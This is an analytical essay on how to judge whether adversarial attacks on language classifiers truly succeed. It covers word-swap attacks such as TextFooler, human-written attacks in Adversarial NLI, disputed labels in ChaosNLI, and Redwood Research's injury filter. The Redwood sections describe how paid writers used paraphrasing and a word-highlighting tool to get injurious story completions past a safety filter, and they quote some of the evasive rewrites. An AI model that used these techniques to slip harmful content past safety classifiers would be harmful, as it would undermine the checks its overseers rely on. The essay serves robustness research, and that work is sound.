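*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler's attack on a classifier of film reviews. The original sentence was "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." In the altered version, they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike." The classifier's output changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack if the altered review keeps the original's positive label, but most readers would presumably call it negative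 too, in which case the classifier was right and the attack did not fool it.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced an earlier program called GeneticAttack, reported that people still classified the program's altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues thought it was wrong to ask about similarity, because people may call two texts similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the 4 for "agree".

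The researchers then made TextFooler stricter. They used human ratings to help choose new similarity thresholds, raising the minimum for words from 0.5 to 0.9 and setting the minimum for sentences at 0.98. They also rejected any change in which a grammar checker found a new error. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers commonly adapted for classification at the time.

| Dataset | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
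|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, and the grammar check contributed little to this drop. On MR, the rate was 10.6%. It would have been 11.6% without the grammar check and 52.9% without the limit on word similarity.

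These drops don't mean that 71 to 88 of every 100 attacks were false successes, because a strict threshold discards good alterations along with bad ones, and an alteration can change the meaning of a review without changing its label. *TCAB* (2022) had five workers label each of 5,581 attacked texts to check whether the original label still held, and it notes that studies of overall meaning often find much lower rates of preservation. Some labels did change, as when a program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The stricter program can also let such cases through, because individual alterations can fail even when the average score is good. The real success rate is probably between the two columns, but it can't be determined from meaning scores.

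The choice of thresholds also affected which attack looked better. Published results favored TextFooler over GeneticAttack, but TextFooler had used a looser similarity limit. Morris and colleagues compared the two search methods under the same limits. With the loose limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. With the strict limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap small enough to be chance in a sample of 1,000 reviews. TextFooler's reported lead came from weaker checks on whether the edits preserved the label, not from a better search.

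*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attack methods fooled the classifier but often failed to preserve the original label. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, for every attack tested and whether or not they saw the surrounding text. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to swap the words themselves while preserving the meaning, and they did no better than the programs. This suggests that the problem lies partly in word substitution itself, since a sentence may have no substitute words that both fool the classifier and preserve the meaning.

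Researchers still use these programs, although *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) criticized papers on text attacks for neglecting or ignoring human readers. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies them to papers that language models review. In one example, a program called BERT-Attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". This reverses the technical claim, so a reviewer that gives the altered paper a different score hasn't necessarily made an error.

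### What readers rejected in Adversarial GLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, put human readers at the end of a longer series of checks. They wanted a test set of attacked sentences for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. One task is to tell positive from negative film reviews, another is to recognize duplicate questions, and the remaining three concern whether one text supports or answers another. Programs generated the attacks against three models, and each example then had to pass three stages:

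1. It had to fool the other two models as well as the one it was made for.
2. If the attack swapped words, it could change at most 15% of them. For attacks that rewrote whole sentences, the researchers kept the versions with the highest similarity scores.
3. Five crowd workers labeled it. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

The workers had first passed a test on ordinary examples. The table shows what happened to the examples from five word-swap programs, as a percentage of all attacks that fooled their target model.

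| Task | Didn't fool the other models | Changed too many words | Readers didn't agree | Readers agreed on a new label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Inference (RTE) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

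In Wang and colleagues' study, automatic filters removed about 80% of the examples before anyone read them. The largest filter doesn't test validity, since an attack that fools only one model can still be valid. Readers saw about 19% of the examples and rejected about 12%. These figures don't support the paper's summary that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the readers too.

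The readers rejected a large share of the examples they saw, though, including 53% for film reviews, 58–70% for RTE, QQP and QNLI, and 71% for MNLI. Some of these rejections reflect the readers' own mistakes. On unaltered sentences, individual readers gave the official label 89% of the time for film reviews and 80% for MNLI. If their errors were independent, about 9% of unaltered reviews and 25% of unaltered MNLI pairs would fail the four-vote rule. The attacks probably caused the rest of the rejections.

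These percentages are hard to extend to the examples that nobody read. The limit on changed words should have removed many invalid examples. The requirement to fool all three models may have favored them, because every competent model should label a sentence negative if it has truly become negative.

The examples that passed these checks still caused real errors. DeBERTa, the best model tested, averaged 60.9 on the finished test set, compared with 92.7 on ordinary GLUE. The set also includes human-written attacks and attacks that add irrelevant text, neither of which went through the checks.

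### Attacks that people write and other people confirm

In the other approach, people carry out the attack. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach for natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a short passage (the context) and a statement about it (the hypothesis). The model has to decide whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral).

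A paid writer received a context and a target label, for example "contradiction", and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. Once the model gave a different label, the writer explained why it might have failed, and two other people, the verifiers, labeled the pair. If both gave the writer's label, the example counted as a verified model error. If only one did, a third verifier broke the tie. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the example could be used only for training. The researchers discarded examples without any agreement. Writers earned a bonus for verified model errors.

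Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each against a stronger model that had learned from the earlier rounds. They report an unverified error rate, which accepts the writer's label, and a verified rate, which counts only confirmed errors. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how much higher the unverified rate is.

| Round | Unverified error rate | Verified error rate | Overstatement |
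|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 106% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 103% |
| All | 18.54% | 9.52% | 95% |

Without verification, the study would have reported about twice as many successes as the verifiers confirmed. The overstatement grew after the first round, as in the earlier example of a filter with a falling miss rate, because the model improved while the people did not. Verified errors fell by 56% between rounds 1 and 2, but unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter, from 11.4% to 8.5% of all examples.

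Some unconfirmed errors were still real errors, because the verifiers can choose a third label that neither the writer nor the model gave. If a writer intended "contradiction", the model answered "entailment" and the verifiers chose "neutral", the model was still wrong, but the verified rate appears to leave this case out. It also misses any errors that the model and the writer shared, because nobody checked the examples on which they agreed. The verified rate is probably much closer to the truth, but it isn't exact.

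Models learned much more from the verified errors than from the unverified examples. In the later rounds, models trained only on unverified examples performed at chance level.

### Verified labels that remain open to dispute

Two or three people can agree on a label that another careful reader would reject. In one verified example, a story says that a man called Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer's hypothesis, intended as a contradiction, was that he gave some of it. Both verifiers agreed with the writer, so the model's answer of "entailment" was counted as an error. "Some" suggests "not all" in everyday conversation, but in logic anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it, so the model's answer is defensible.

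Another verified label is now out of date. The context describes a 2004 horror film and the 1978 film it remade, and the hypothesis reads "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The writer explained that this followed because it was 2019, and both verifiers chose "entailment". A model that correctly rejects the hypothesis in 2026 will be marked wrong.

A linguist examined 500 verified examples from each round and flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.68 and 0.72 among the writers and the first two verifiers, close to the 0.70 for SNLI, an ordinary inference dataset. This comparison somewhat favors the attacked examples, because the researchers calculated kappa after removing the pairs that verification had rejected.

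### A hundred labels for one sentence pair

Three verifiers are too few to distinguish a mistaken vote from real disagreement among readers. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset of 4,645 examples with 100 labels each. The researchers chose 3,113 of these examples from SNLI and MNLI because the original five labelers had split three to two.

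In one of these pairs, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labelers chose "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neutral", as she might have nothing playing. In another, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The original labelers again split three to two, but the new ones split 50 to 50 between "entailment" and "neutral". The workers got about 8% of a set of clear test questions wrong, so the seven dissenting labels on the headphones pair could all be mistakes. That error rate can't explain the even split on the parachute pair, which is indeterminate, so its official label depended on which five people happened to read it.

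ChaosNLI contains new labels for the disputed pairs in the SNLI and MNLI development sets, the parts set aside for checking models. The majority label changed for 25% of the relabeled SNLI pairs and 32% of the relabeled MNLI pairs, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. The true shares may be somewhat higher because the other pairs weren't relabeled. ChaosNLI also covers the whole development set of a third dataset, which originally had one label per example, and the label changed for 10.6% of those examples.

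The same reasoning shows what verification in Adversarial NLI can do. Suppose a share $q$ of all readers would give a pair the writer's label. The verifiers confirm it if the first two both agree, or if one of them does and the third agrees too. With independent readers, the probability of this is

$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)\,q = q^2(3-2q).$$

For the headphones pair, $q$ is 0.93 if the writer intended "neutral", and the verifiers would confirm that label 98.6% of the time. If the writer intended "entailment", they would confirm it 1.4% of the time. Verification therefore sorts clear cases well. For the parachute pair, $q$ is 0.5 for either label the writer might have intended, and the probability of confirmation is also 0.5. Half of such attacks would count as verified model errors, even though half of all readers would agree with the model's answer.

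### Why attackers are drawn to indeterminate inputs

Indeterminate inputs matter because they are more common among attacks than elsewhere. An attacker keeps trying until the model's output differs from the intended label, which happens most often on inputs that people label differently. In ChaosNLI, model accuracy fell from about 90% on the sentence pairs with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Human labels for low-agreement pairs conflict, so a small rewording can change the output of a model trained on them.

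Suppose 5% of a writer's hypotheses form evenly split pairs like the parachute one, and the model disagrees with the writer on half of these but on only 10% of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 25 split pairs and 95 clear ones look like model errors, so split pairs make up 21% of the apparent successes. If the verifiers then confirm half of those split pairs and all of the clear ones, the share falls to about 12%, which is still more than twice the original 5%.

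These numbers are made up, and the linguist's 3–4% suggests that the real share in Adversarial NLI was lower, although one expert reading alone can easily miss a second interpretation. The bonus gave writers a reason to avoid hypotheses that the verifiers might reject. When a program swaps the words, no such incentive works against unclear sentences. The votes in Adversarial GLUE are consistent with this. About 40% of the examples shown to readers failed because too few of them agreed, compared with about 23% that had clearly acquired a new label.

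### Separating mistakes from legitimate readings

If 20 people out of 100 choose "contradiction", they may have misread the sentence or they may have a good reason, and the labels alone don't show which. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators to explain their labels. Four annotators labeled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label and had to explain each label in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

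The study counts a label as a mistake if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanations for it. Of the 878 different labels given to the pairs, 129 (15%) were mistakes by this test, which left 749, or 1.50 per pair. A second test kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted an explanation for it, which left 642, or 1.28 per pair. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.35 before these checks to 0.50 after the annotators reviewed their own labels and 0.69 after others reviewed them. Mistakes therefore explained a good part of the disagreement, but many pairs still had more than one defensible label.

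The two tests can contradict each other. In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected this explanation, presumably on noticing that the text gives only a lower limit. That makes the label a mistake by the first test, but it is valid by the second because two of the other annotators accepted the explanation. The first test seems right here, but it can also fail, because people can stand by a mistake, or abandon a sound reading after seeing that nobody shares it.

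The pairs came from the disputed part of MNLI, so the 15% is not an error rate for labels in general. The method is also slow, which may be why attack studies rarely do anything similar. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or about 20 minutes of work per pair.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the repeated judgments in VariErr NLI to estimate separately how difficult each pair is and how consistently the annotators differ. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses ChaosNLI to test whether a language model's probabilities match the spread of human labels.

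### Language models as validity checkers

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether programs could find the mistaken labels. GPT-4 did better than the other automatic methods but worse than people. More recent attack studies nonetheless use language models to check whether an attacked text is valid, because a model can process thousands of examples cheaply.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) rewrites inputs so that language models give unfounded answers. The attack is valid only if the rewritten input means the same as the original, which another language model judges. Two people checked 150 randomly chosen examples using the same written rules. On whether the meaning was the same, the judge model's agreement with the two people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.680 and 0.639, and their agreement with each other was 0.634.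 On whether the answer was unfounded, the judge model's agreement with them was 0.799 and 0.860, and their agreement with each other was 0.792.

By this measure, the judge is about as good as one more human reader. But agreement between the people on meaning was far from perfect, so matching them is a modest standard. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, was also one of the models under attack. If it misreads a rewritten input, it may answer wrongly and also label the meaning unchanged, and the study would count a false success. The researchers checked for bias by comparing the judge's agreement with people on its own answers and on GPT-5-nano's, and found little difference. This comparison covered only verdicts on unfounded answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge and the target misread the same rewrites.

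A validity checker can also look more reliable on a random sample than it is on the inputs that attacks favor. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which is not an attack study, five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language model's agreement with the most common human label depended heavily on how much the people agreed with each other. When they were unanimous, the model scored 0.93 on a yes-or-no question but only 0.63 on a graded rating, and it did worse on disputed items. An attack search finds more disputed items than a random sample would, so a study should measure its checker's agreement with people on the attacks it counts as successes.

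## A filter for injuries in stories, attacked by paid writers

The injury filter mentioned earlier came from a 2022 project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers paid writers to get sentences containing injuries past the filter. No program could check whether a sentence contained an injury, so other people judged each one. The researchers hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced a sentence containing an injury.

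Ziegler and colleagues deliberately chose a task whose results people had to check. Filan asked why in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview with the study's first author. Ziegler answered that researchers will at some point have to deal with harms that nobody can define formally, and that an automatic checker would tempt them to consult it far more often than they could consult people. Ziegler and colleagues imagine paying people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, while the finished system might produce hundreds of millions. They therefore rely on human judgments that are slow and expensive to collect, and they assume that these judgments are right.

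### The generator, the filter and the rule

The stories came from GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model that the researchers trained further on fan fiction. The model reads a three-sentence prompt and writes a fourth sentence, the completion. The paper calls the four sentences together a snippet. The filter is a smaller model, with 304 million parameters, that scores each completion from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the completion and draws another, up to 100 times. An attack succeeds if a completion contains an injury but scores below the threshold.

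The researchers set the filter's threshold at about 0.2%, as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. At that threshold, the system rejected 50–60% of the completions it drew. Readers preferred the filtered completions to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. A threshold this low leaves few injuries for attackers to find, and those the filter misses tend to be hard to recognize.

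The injury rule described earlier also required the injury to have begun by the end of the completion. A longer document covered special cases. Labelers answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". More than 100 people labeled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. New labelers had to match the researchers' answers on ten test snippets. The researchers didn't tell labelers where a snippet came from, so that they wouldn't expect an injury in a snippet from an attack.

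The researchers handled uncertain training labels cautiously. Most training snippets got only one label, and the filter learned to treat "Unsure" as "Yes". If two labels conflicted and neither a staff member's label nor a majority settled it, the researchers used the label closer to "Yes". In training, this caution at worst makes the filter block some harmless sentences, but in an evaluation it counts doubtful sentences as successful attacks. Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad for evaluation. He would have preferred a narrow definition for counting failures and a broader one for training, to leave a safety margin between them.

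### From submission to confirmed success

Writers worked on a web page that showed the filter's score as they edited. During training, they could submit a snippet if its score was below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. Other people then labeled it. The researchers trained a new filter on the results, including the snippets that had turned out to be harmless, and started the next attack.

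The researchers used three attacks in turn. In the first, writers invented snippets without help. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, with instructions to keep any hint of injury, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter passed. In the third, writers rewrote violent snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score. The tool also suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

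| Snippets that passed the filter | Number | Labeled injurious | Snippets per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 2.2 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% | 4.8 |
| Rewritten with the tool, for training | 4,904 | 62% | 1.6 |
| Rewritten with the tool, for testing | 1,584 | 84% | 1.2 |

Trusting the writers would have roughly doubled the number of successes counted in the first attack, about the same overstatement as in Adversarial NLI. Assuming that GPT-3 preserved the injuries would have multiplied the count by almost five.

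The figure for paraphrases is low partly because the filter selects for paraphrases that lost the injury, so GPT-3 may still have kept the injury in most of them. Suppose that 80 of 100 paraphrases keep the injury and the filter catches 90% of those, leaving 8. If the filter passes 15 of the 20 harmless paraphrases, only 8 of the 23 survivors, or 35%, contain an injury. These numbers are made up, but any automatic rewriting attack faces the same selection, which gets stronger as the filter improves.

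The rewriting tool had a similar weakness, since a word that lowers the score may do so by removing the injury. Ziegler and colleagues show one snippet at several stages over 23 minutes. At first, a character expects to search over a hundred bodies in a building, and the filter scores the snippet at 0.67. By the end, the score is 0.002, and the character is ready to go "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" in a maze. The phrase could still refer to about a hundred corpses, or it could be a simile for how somebody runs, in which case the filter was right to pass it.

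Writers got better at producing snippets that labelers would confirm. The researchers showed them the labels for some of their work and tracked how often labelers answered "Yes". When the tool-assisted attack began, labelers answered "Yes" to 40% of submissions, "Unsure" to 30% and "No" to 30%. By the end, the figures were 70%, 20% and 10%. Writers may have learned either to keep the injury clear or what these labelers would accept. The researchers observed that many "Yes" snippets were still borderline under the definition.

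### The missing "Unsure" button

Labelers had different options for the training and test rewrites, so the rise from 62% to 84% between the two may not mean that the attack improved. A miscommunication with the company that supplied the labelers had left "Unsure" off the form for ordinary test snippets. The researchers then removed it for the test rewrites as well, to keep all the test data consistent. They write that many borderline snippets received a "Yes" as a result.

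The change in the form could account for the whole rise, even if the writers didn't improve. At the end of training, the split was 70% "Yes", 20% "Unsure" and 10% "No". If labelers without an "Unsure" button put 14 of those 20 points under "Yes" and the rest under "No", the "Yes" share would be 84%. The writers' task had also become harder, because a test rewrite had to score below about 0.2% instead of 5%.

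A later figure is consistent with this. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a post reassessing the study, gives 79% as the share of positive labels among the training rewrites, while the paper gives 62%. The post doesn't explain the difference, but 79% would make sense if it counts "Unsure" as positive, as the training did. In that case, the comparable rise is from 79% to 84%.

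### How often the labelers disagreed

The 10.2% disagreement rate on adversarial snippets, mentioned earlier, is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Ziegler and colleagues base it on 351 snippets on which the two labelers differed. That rate implies about 3,440 adversarial snippets, but the paper's table of datasets lists only 1,584 test rewrites. If all 351 disagreements concern those rewrites, the rate is 22%. Counting both labels on each rewrite gives a denominator of 3,168 and a rate of 11.1%, which still doesn't match, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

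By either figure, labelers disagreed far more often about attacks than about ordinary snippets, where the rate was 0.39%. But this comparison exaggerates the attack's effect on the labels, because most ordinary snippets contain nothing that resembles an injury. A fairer comparison would use only the 2,447 ordinary snippets with an injury. The rate among them would be 16% if all 391 disagreements over ordinary snippets fell on those, and much lower if most fell on harmless snippets. Without knowing how those disagreements were divided, we can't tell how much of the disagreement over attacks comes from the rewriting and how much from injuries that are hard to judge in any story.

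### Four misses, one of them clear

On ordinary snippets, the four filters in the study missed two, three, two and two injuries. These counts overlap and cover only four different snippets, and the researchers commented on each. In one, which they called clearly injurious, a speaker says she won't die forgotten, and the completion adds "Not like Alex", which reveals a new death. Another mentions somebody's past life, which implies that the person once died. The researchers considered it "technically injurious" but far from a direct description. In a third, somebody with a cut arm may have to stay for a couple of nights, which arguably means the injuries are worse than the prompt suggested. The fourth is the greeting quoted earlier, to a friend who hadn't looked so good.

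All four may well count under the written rule. If only the clear case counted, the first three filters would each have one miss and the final filter none. The published counts show no benefit from training on attacks, while the narrower counts would seem to show a small benefit. There are too few misses for either comparison to mean much, and nobody reread the ordinary injuries that the filters caught to see how many were clear.

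The researchers also estimated how often the complete system would output an injury, which requires more than counting misses. Some prompts invite violence, so the system has to draw many completions before the filter accepts one, and each draw is another chance for a miss. They therefore weighted every accepted snippet $i$ by $w_i = 1/\hat p_i$, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of 100 fresh completions for the same prompt that the filter accepts. With $c_i = 1$ for snippets labeled injurious and $c_i = 0$ for the rest, the estimated failure rate is

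$$\hat F = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the filter accepts only 5% of the completions for some prompt, a miss there counts 20 times as much as a miss on a prompt where it accepts everything, so a single doubtful label can change the result a lot. The estimate was 0.0030% for the first filter (95% interval 0 to 0.0070%) and 0.0022% for the last (0 to 0.0056%). The researchers think the true uncertainty is larger, because a test set with so few misses has probably left out some rare, heavily weighted ones.

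### Minutes per confirmed success

An ordinary success rate can't compare the filters under attack. Writers could submit only what the filter had passed, so each filter misses 100% of the confirmed attacks aimed at it. The researchers did test every filter on attacks aimed at the others, and the later filters missed fewer of them. But for their main measure they divided the total time that writers spent attacking a filter by the number of rewrites that labelers confirmed. If a writer needs $t$ minutes per submission and labelers confirm a share $k$ of submissions, the time per confirmed success is

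$$T = \frac{t}{k}.$$

An early, informal trial shows how much $k$ matters. One contractor used the tool against a filter that had already learned from the first two attacks. The contractor submitted a snippet every 7 minutes but had a confirmed success only every 20, so labelers confirmed about 35% of the submissions. Counting every submission as a success would have made the attack seem almost three times as fast.

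The same contractor then worked without the tool and succeeded once in three and a half hours, which suggested that the tool made the attack ten times faster. But a single success is weak evidence, because if successes arrive at random, a true average of about 40 minutes per success could also produce this result. The researchers ran a larger comparison for the later version of the paper, and the advantage shrank to less than a factor of two.

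| Filter | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 13 minutes (12–14) | 20 minutes (16–24) |
| After training on all three attacks | 26 minutes (24–29) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Training on attacks doubled the time with the tool and multiplied it by 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5) without it. In the main test with the tool, the researchers assigned each contractor a filter at random each day, without saying which one, and tracked working hours over 14 days. The time measurements are therefore fairly reliable. The number of confirmed successes depends on the labels, so the missing "Unsure" button matters here too.

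Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the confirmed attacks on the first filter and 30% of those on the last would have been labeled "Unsure" if labelers had had that option. Without those snippets, the times would be 14.4 and 37.1 minutes, so training would have increased the time by a factor of 2.6 instead of 2. If borderline snippets were more common among attacks on the better filter, as the evidence suggests, the mistake made the training look less effective than it was.

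### Successes near the edge of the definition

Ziegler and colleagues found that the rewrites that fooled later filters were less egregious. One researcher rated how egregious ten confirmed rewrites per filter were, from 1 to 10, without knowing which filter each had fooled. The average was 6.0 for the first filter and 4.6 for the last. Each average has a margin of error of about 1.1, so the difference of 1.4 has a margin of about 1.6 and could be due to chance.

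The examples fit the trend. In the worst of the ten attacks against the first filter, someone says that a character's injured hand is "your only one", which reveals that the other is missing. In the worst against the last filter, a woman who has just died sees her mother in the afterlife, and the completion adds that her father is there too. He is probably dead, but the researchers noted that she might be looking at living parents. Another confirmed attack is a text message about snow, which counts as an injury because the sender had agreed to write about the weather if he managed to wound someone.

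The rating combined how severe an injury was with how likely the text made it, so a certain bruise and an uncertain death can get the same score, although only the death raises a question about the label. If the scores fell because the injuries became milder, the successes are as real as before. But more of the successes depend on how labelers resolve doubt if the injuries became less certain. The examples suggest that uncertainty was at least part of the reason, since they include death, which is not a mild injury.

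The final filter missed not only doubtful injuries but also some that were clear enough to label without a second labeler. In about an hour with the tool, a researcher wrote a completion in which a character's heart explodes "and he died instantly". After publication, another attempt took around 40 minutes and produced a similar death, which the filter scored at 0.10%, well below the threshold.

Redwood Research blames the instructions rather than the contractors. Writers had to lower the filter's score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so they moved toward borderline cases, where both the filter and the labels were least reliable. A bonus for clear injuries might have led them away from borderline cases. The contractors' successes showed how hard it was to find the kind of failure they were looking for, but the worst failures were of another kind.

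### What the researchers withdrew

In the post, the researchers withdraw the optimistic tone of the project's original announcement and say they regret giving a misleading impression of what they had achieved. Random sampling still turned up failures, training on attacks hadn't measurably reduced them, and egregious failures remained. The researchers don't conclude that the method can't work, because mistakes in their training could also explain the result.

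They also doubt the doubled attack time, because they think much of the measured gain may have come from a filter that learned to flag the style of the rewrites. The labels can't rule this out, because most of the training rewrites described injuries, and a filter that flags strange phrasing would match the labels on most of them without recognizing injuries. Harmless sentences rewritten with the same tool would be a better test, because such a filter would block those too.

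Another check in the post supports this doubt. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, the filter classified over 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set as harmless, although labelers had marked most such rewrites as injurious. Training had evidently raised some scores above 0.2% without getting the filter to rate these texts as probably injurious. Redwood Research attributes this to the model's small size and to having only about 6,000 adversarial examples. Labeling each borderline text only once can't have made those texts easier to learn.

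### The argument that no better labeler is available

A language model could have written attacks faster than people, and another model could have confirmed them. Ziegler and colleagues explain in an appendix why they did not rely on this. If a model could detect injuries more accurately than their best classifier, they could use it to build a new classifier. They would then be attacking the new classifier, again with nothing better to check it with.

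The argument can be made more exact. Let $f$ be the filter and $g$ another model, and take the sentences that $f$ passes but $g$ flags. Suppose $g$ is right about a share $r$ of them, and that missing an injury costs $C$ times as much as blocking a harmless sentence. Adding $g$ to the filter pays off if $rC > 1-r$. If $f$ is already the best available filter, no such improvement exists, so

$$r \le \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

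If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, at most half of the successes that $g$ confirms can be real. If a miss is 99 times as bad, at most 1% can be. As a developer does more to avoid misses, any remaining model becomes less useful for finding them.

But this holds only for a fixed mix of inputs, and the mix differs between judging attacks and filtering. Suppose a model $g$ flags 90% of injurious sentences and 5% of harmless ones. Among submissions like the test rewrites, of which 84% were injurious, 99% of its flags would be right. Among the ordinary snippets that the first filter passed, about 72,700 were harmless and 2 were injurious, so $g$ would flag some 3,600 harmless snippets and catch 1.8 injurious ones on average, making about one flag in 2,000 right. Real misses are about as rare among these snippets as in the earlier worked example, whereas the writers' efforts make them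 common among the submissions that $g$ judges.

A mediocre filter could therefore judge submissions well, provided attacks on $f$ don't also fool $g$. But if the two models were trained on similar data, $g$ may flag far fewer than 90% of the injuries that got past $f$. To find out, somebody has to label a sample of the attacks by hand.

Filan also objected that if a model is trained to attack the filter and people label what it produces, the researchers gain new labels that the filter never had. Ziegler conceded that the argument had been "a little bit overstated". He still thought that an attacker with the same starting knowledge as the filter, and without much more data, couldn't reliably produce failures. Filan suggested that inspecting a model's internal workings might also provide useful information. Ziegler doubted that this would often help, because ordinary training might already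 have used the same information.

The concession separates finding promising inputs from labeling them. The appendix argument applies to labeling. A model can find promising inputs without knowing more than the filter, as long as it can tell where the filter is likely to be wrong and people do the labeling.

### Rewarding disagreement between two classifiers

The researchers did try to find errors without an outside source of truth. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which the two produced very different outputs. If a snippet has a true label, and one classifier labels it injurious while the other labels it harmless, one of them must be wrong.

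Disagreement between the two classifiers doesn't reveal which one is wrong. The researchers wanted an injury that one classifier had missed, but often got a harmless sentence that the other had wrongly flagged. The language model also kept producing similar texts. The researchers dropped the method without collecting rigorous data on it.

Results for the project's finished filters suggest why false alarms would dominate. The filter trained on paraphrases blocked 27.8% of the harmless test snippets, and the one also trained on tool-assisted rewrites blocked 24.5%. There were 97,586 harmless snippets, so the two filters must have disagreed on at least 3,200 of them. They disagreed on exactly two of the injurious snippets, so more than 99.9% of their disagreements were false alarms. The failed attempt may have used other classifiers, and it compared scores instead of verdicts at a strict threshold,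 so false alarms probably made up a smaller share of the disagreements there.

Disagreement worked better for choosing what people should label. Ziegler told Filan that the team had sent human labelers snippets on which several classifiers disagreed. This made each label more useful than random selection did, but the gain was too small to include in the paper. Both uses of disagreement relied on the same kind of classifier, but here a wrong guess about which one had erred only wasted a labeler's time. Disagreement among reward models also doesn't show which model is wrong, though they disagree over scores rather than classifications.

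### Labelers with more time, information or skill

The appendix argument assumes that developers can turn any better labeler into a filter. Often they can't, because the labeler has something the filter won't have when deployed.

The simplest advantage a labeler can have over the filter is more time for each completion. The filter may have to score 100 completions for a single sentence of a story, while a labeler sees only the few that matter. A large language model might be too expensive to run on every completion but affordable for a few thousand submissions. The project's own filter was small, and Ziegler and colleagues expected that a larger model would avoid many of its mistakes. A larger model might therefore have labeled the submissions more accurately than the filter did. Developers who want to test their largest model have no larger one to use as the labeler, so they could use this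 approach only if the same model judges much better when it can work through each case slowly.

A labeler can also have more information than a filter in use, which gets only the finished text. Someone who sees the original snippet and every edit can notice where an injury turned into a figure of speech, and someone who can ask the writer will learn what the message about snow was supposed to mean. But a labeler who knows the writer's intention may find an injury that an ordinary reader wouldn't see. The project's labelers did not have this extra information.

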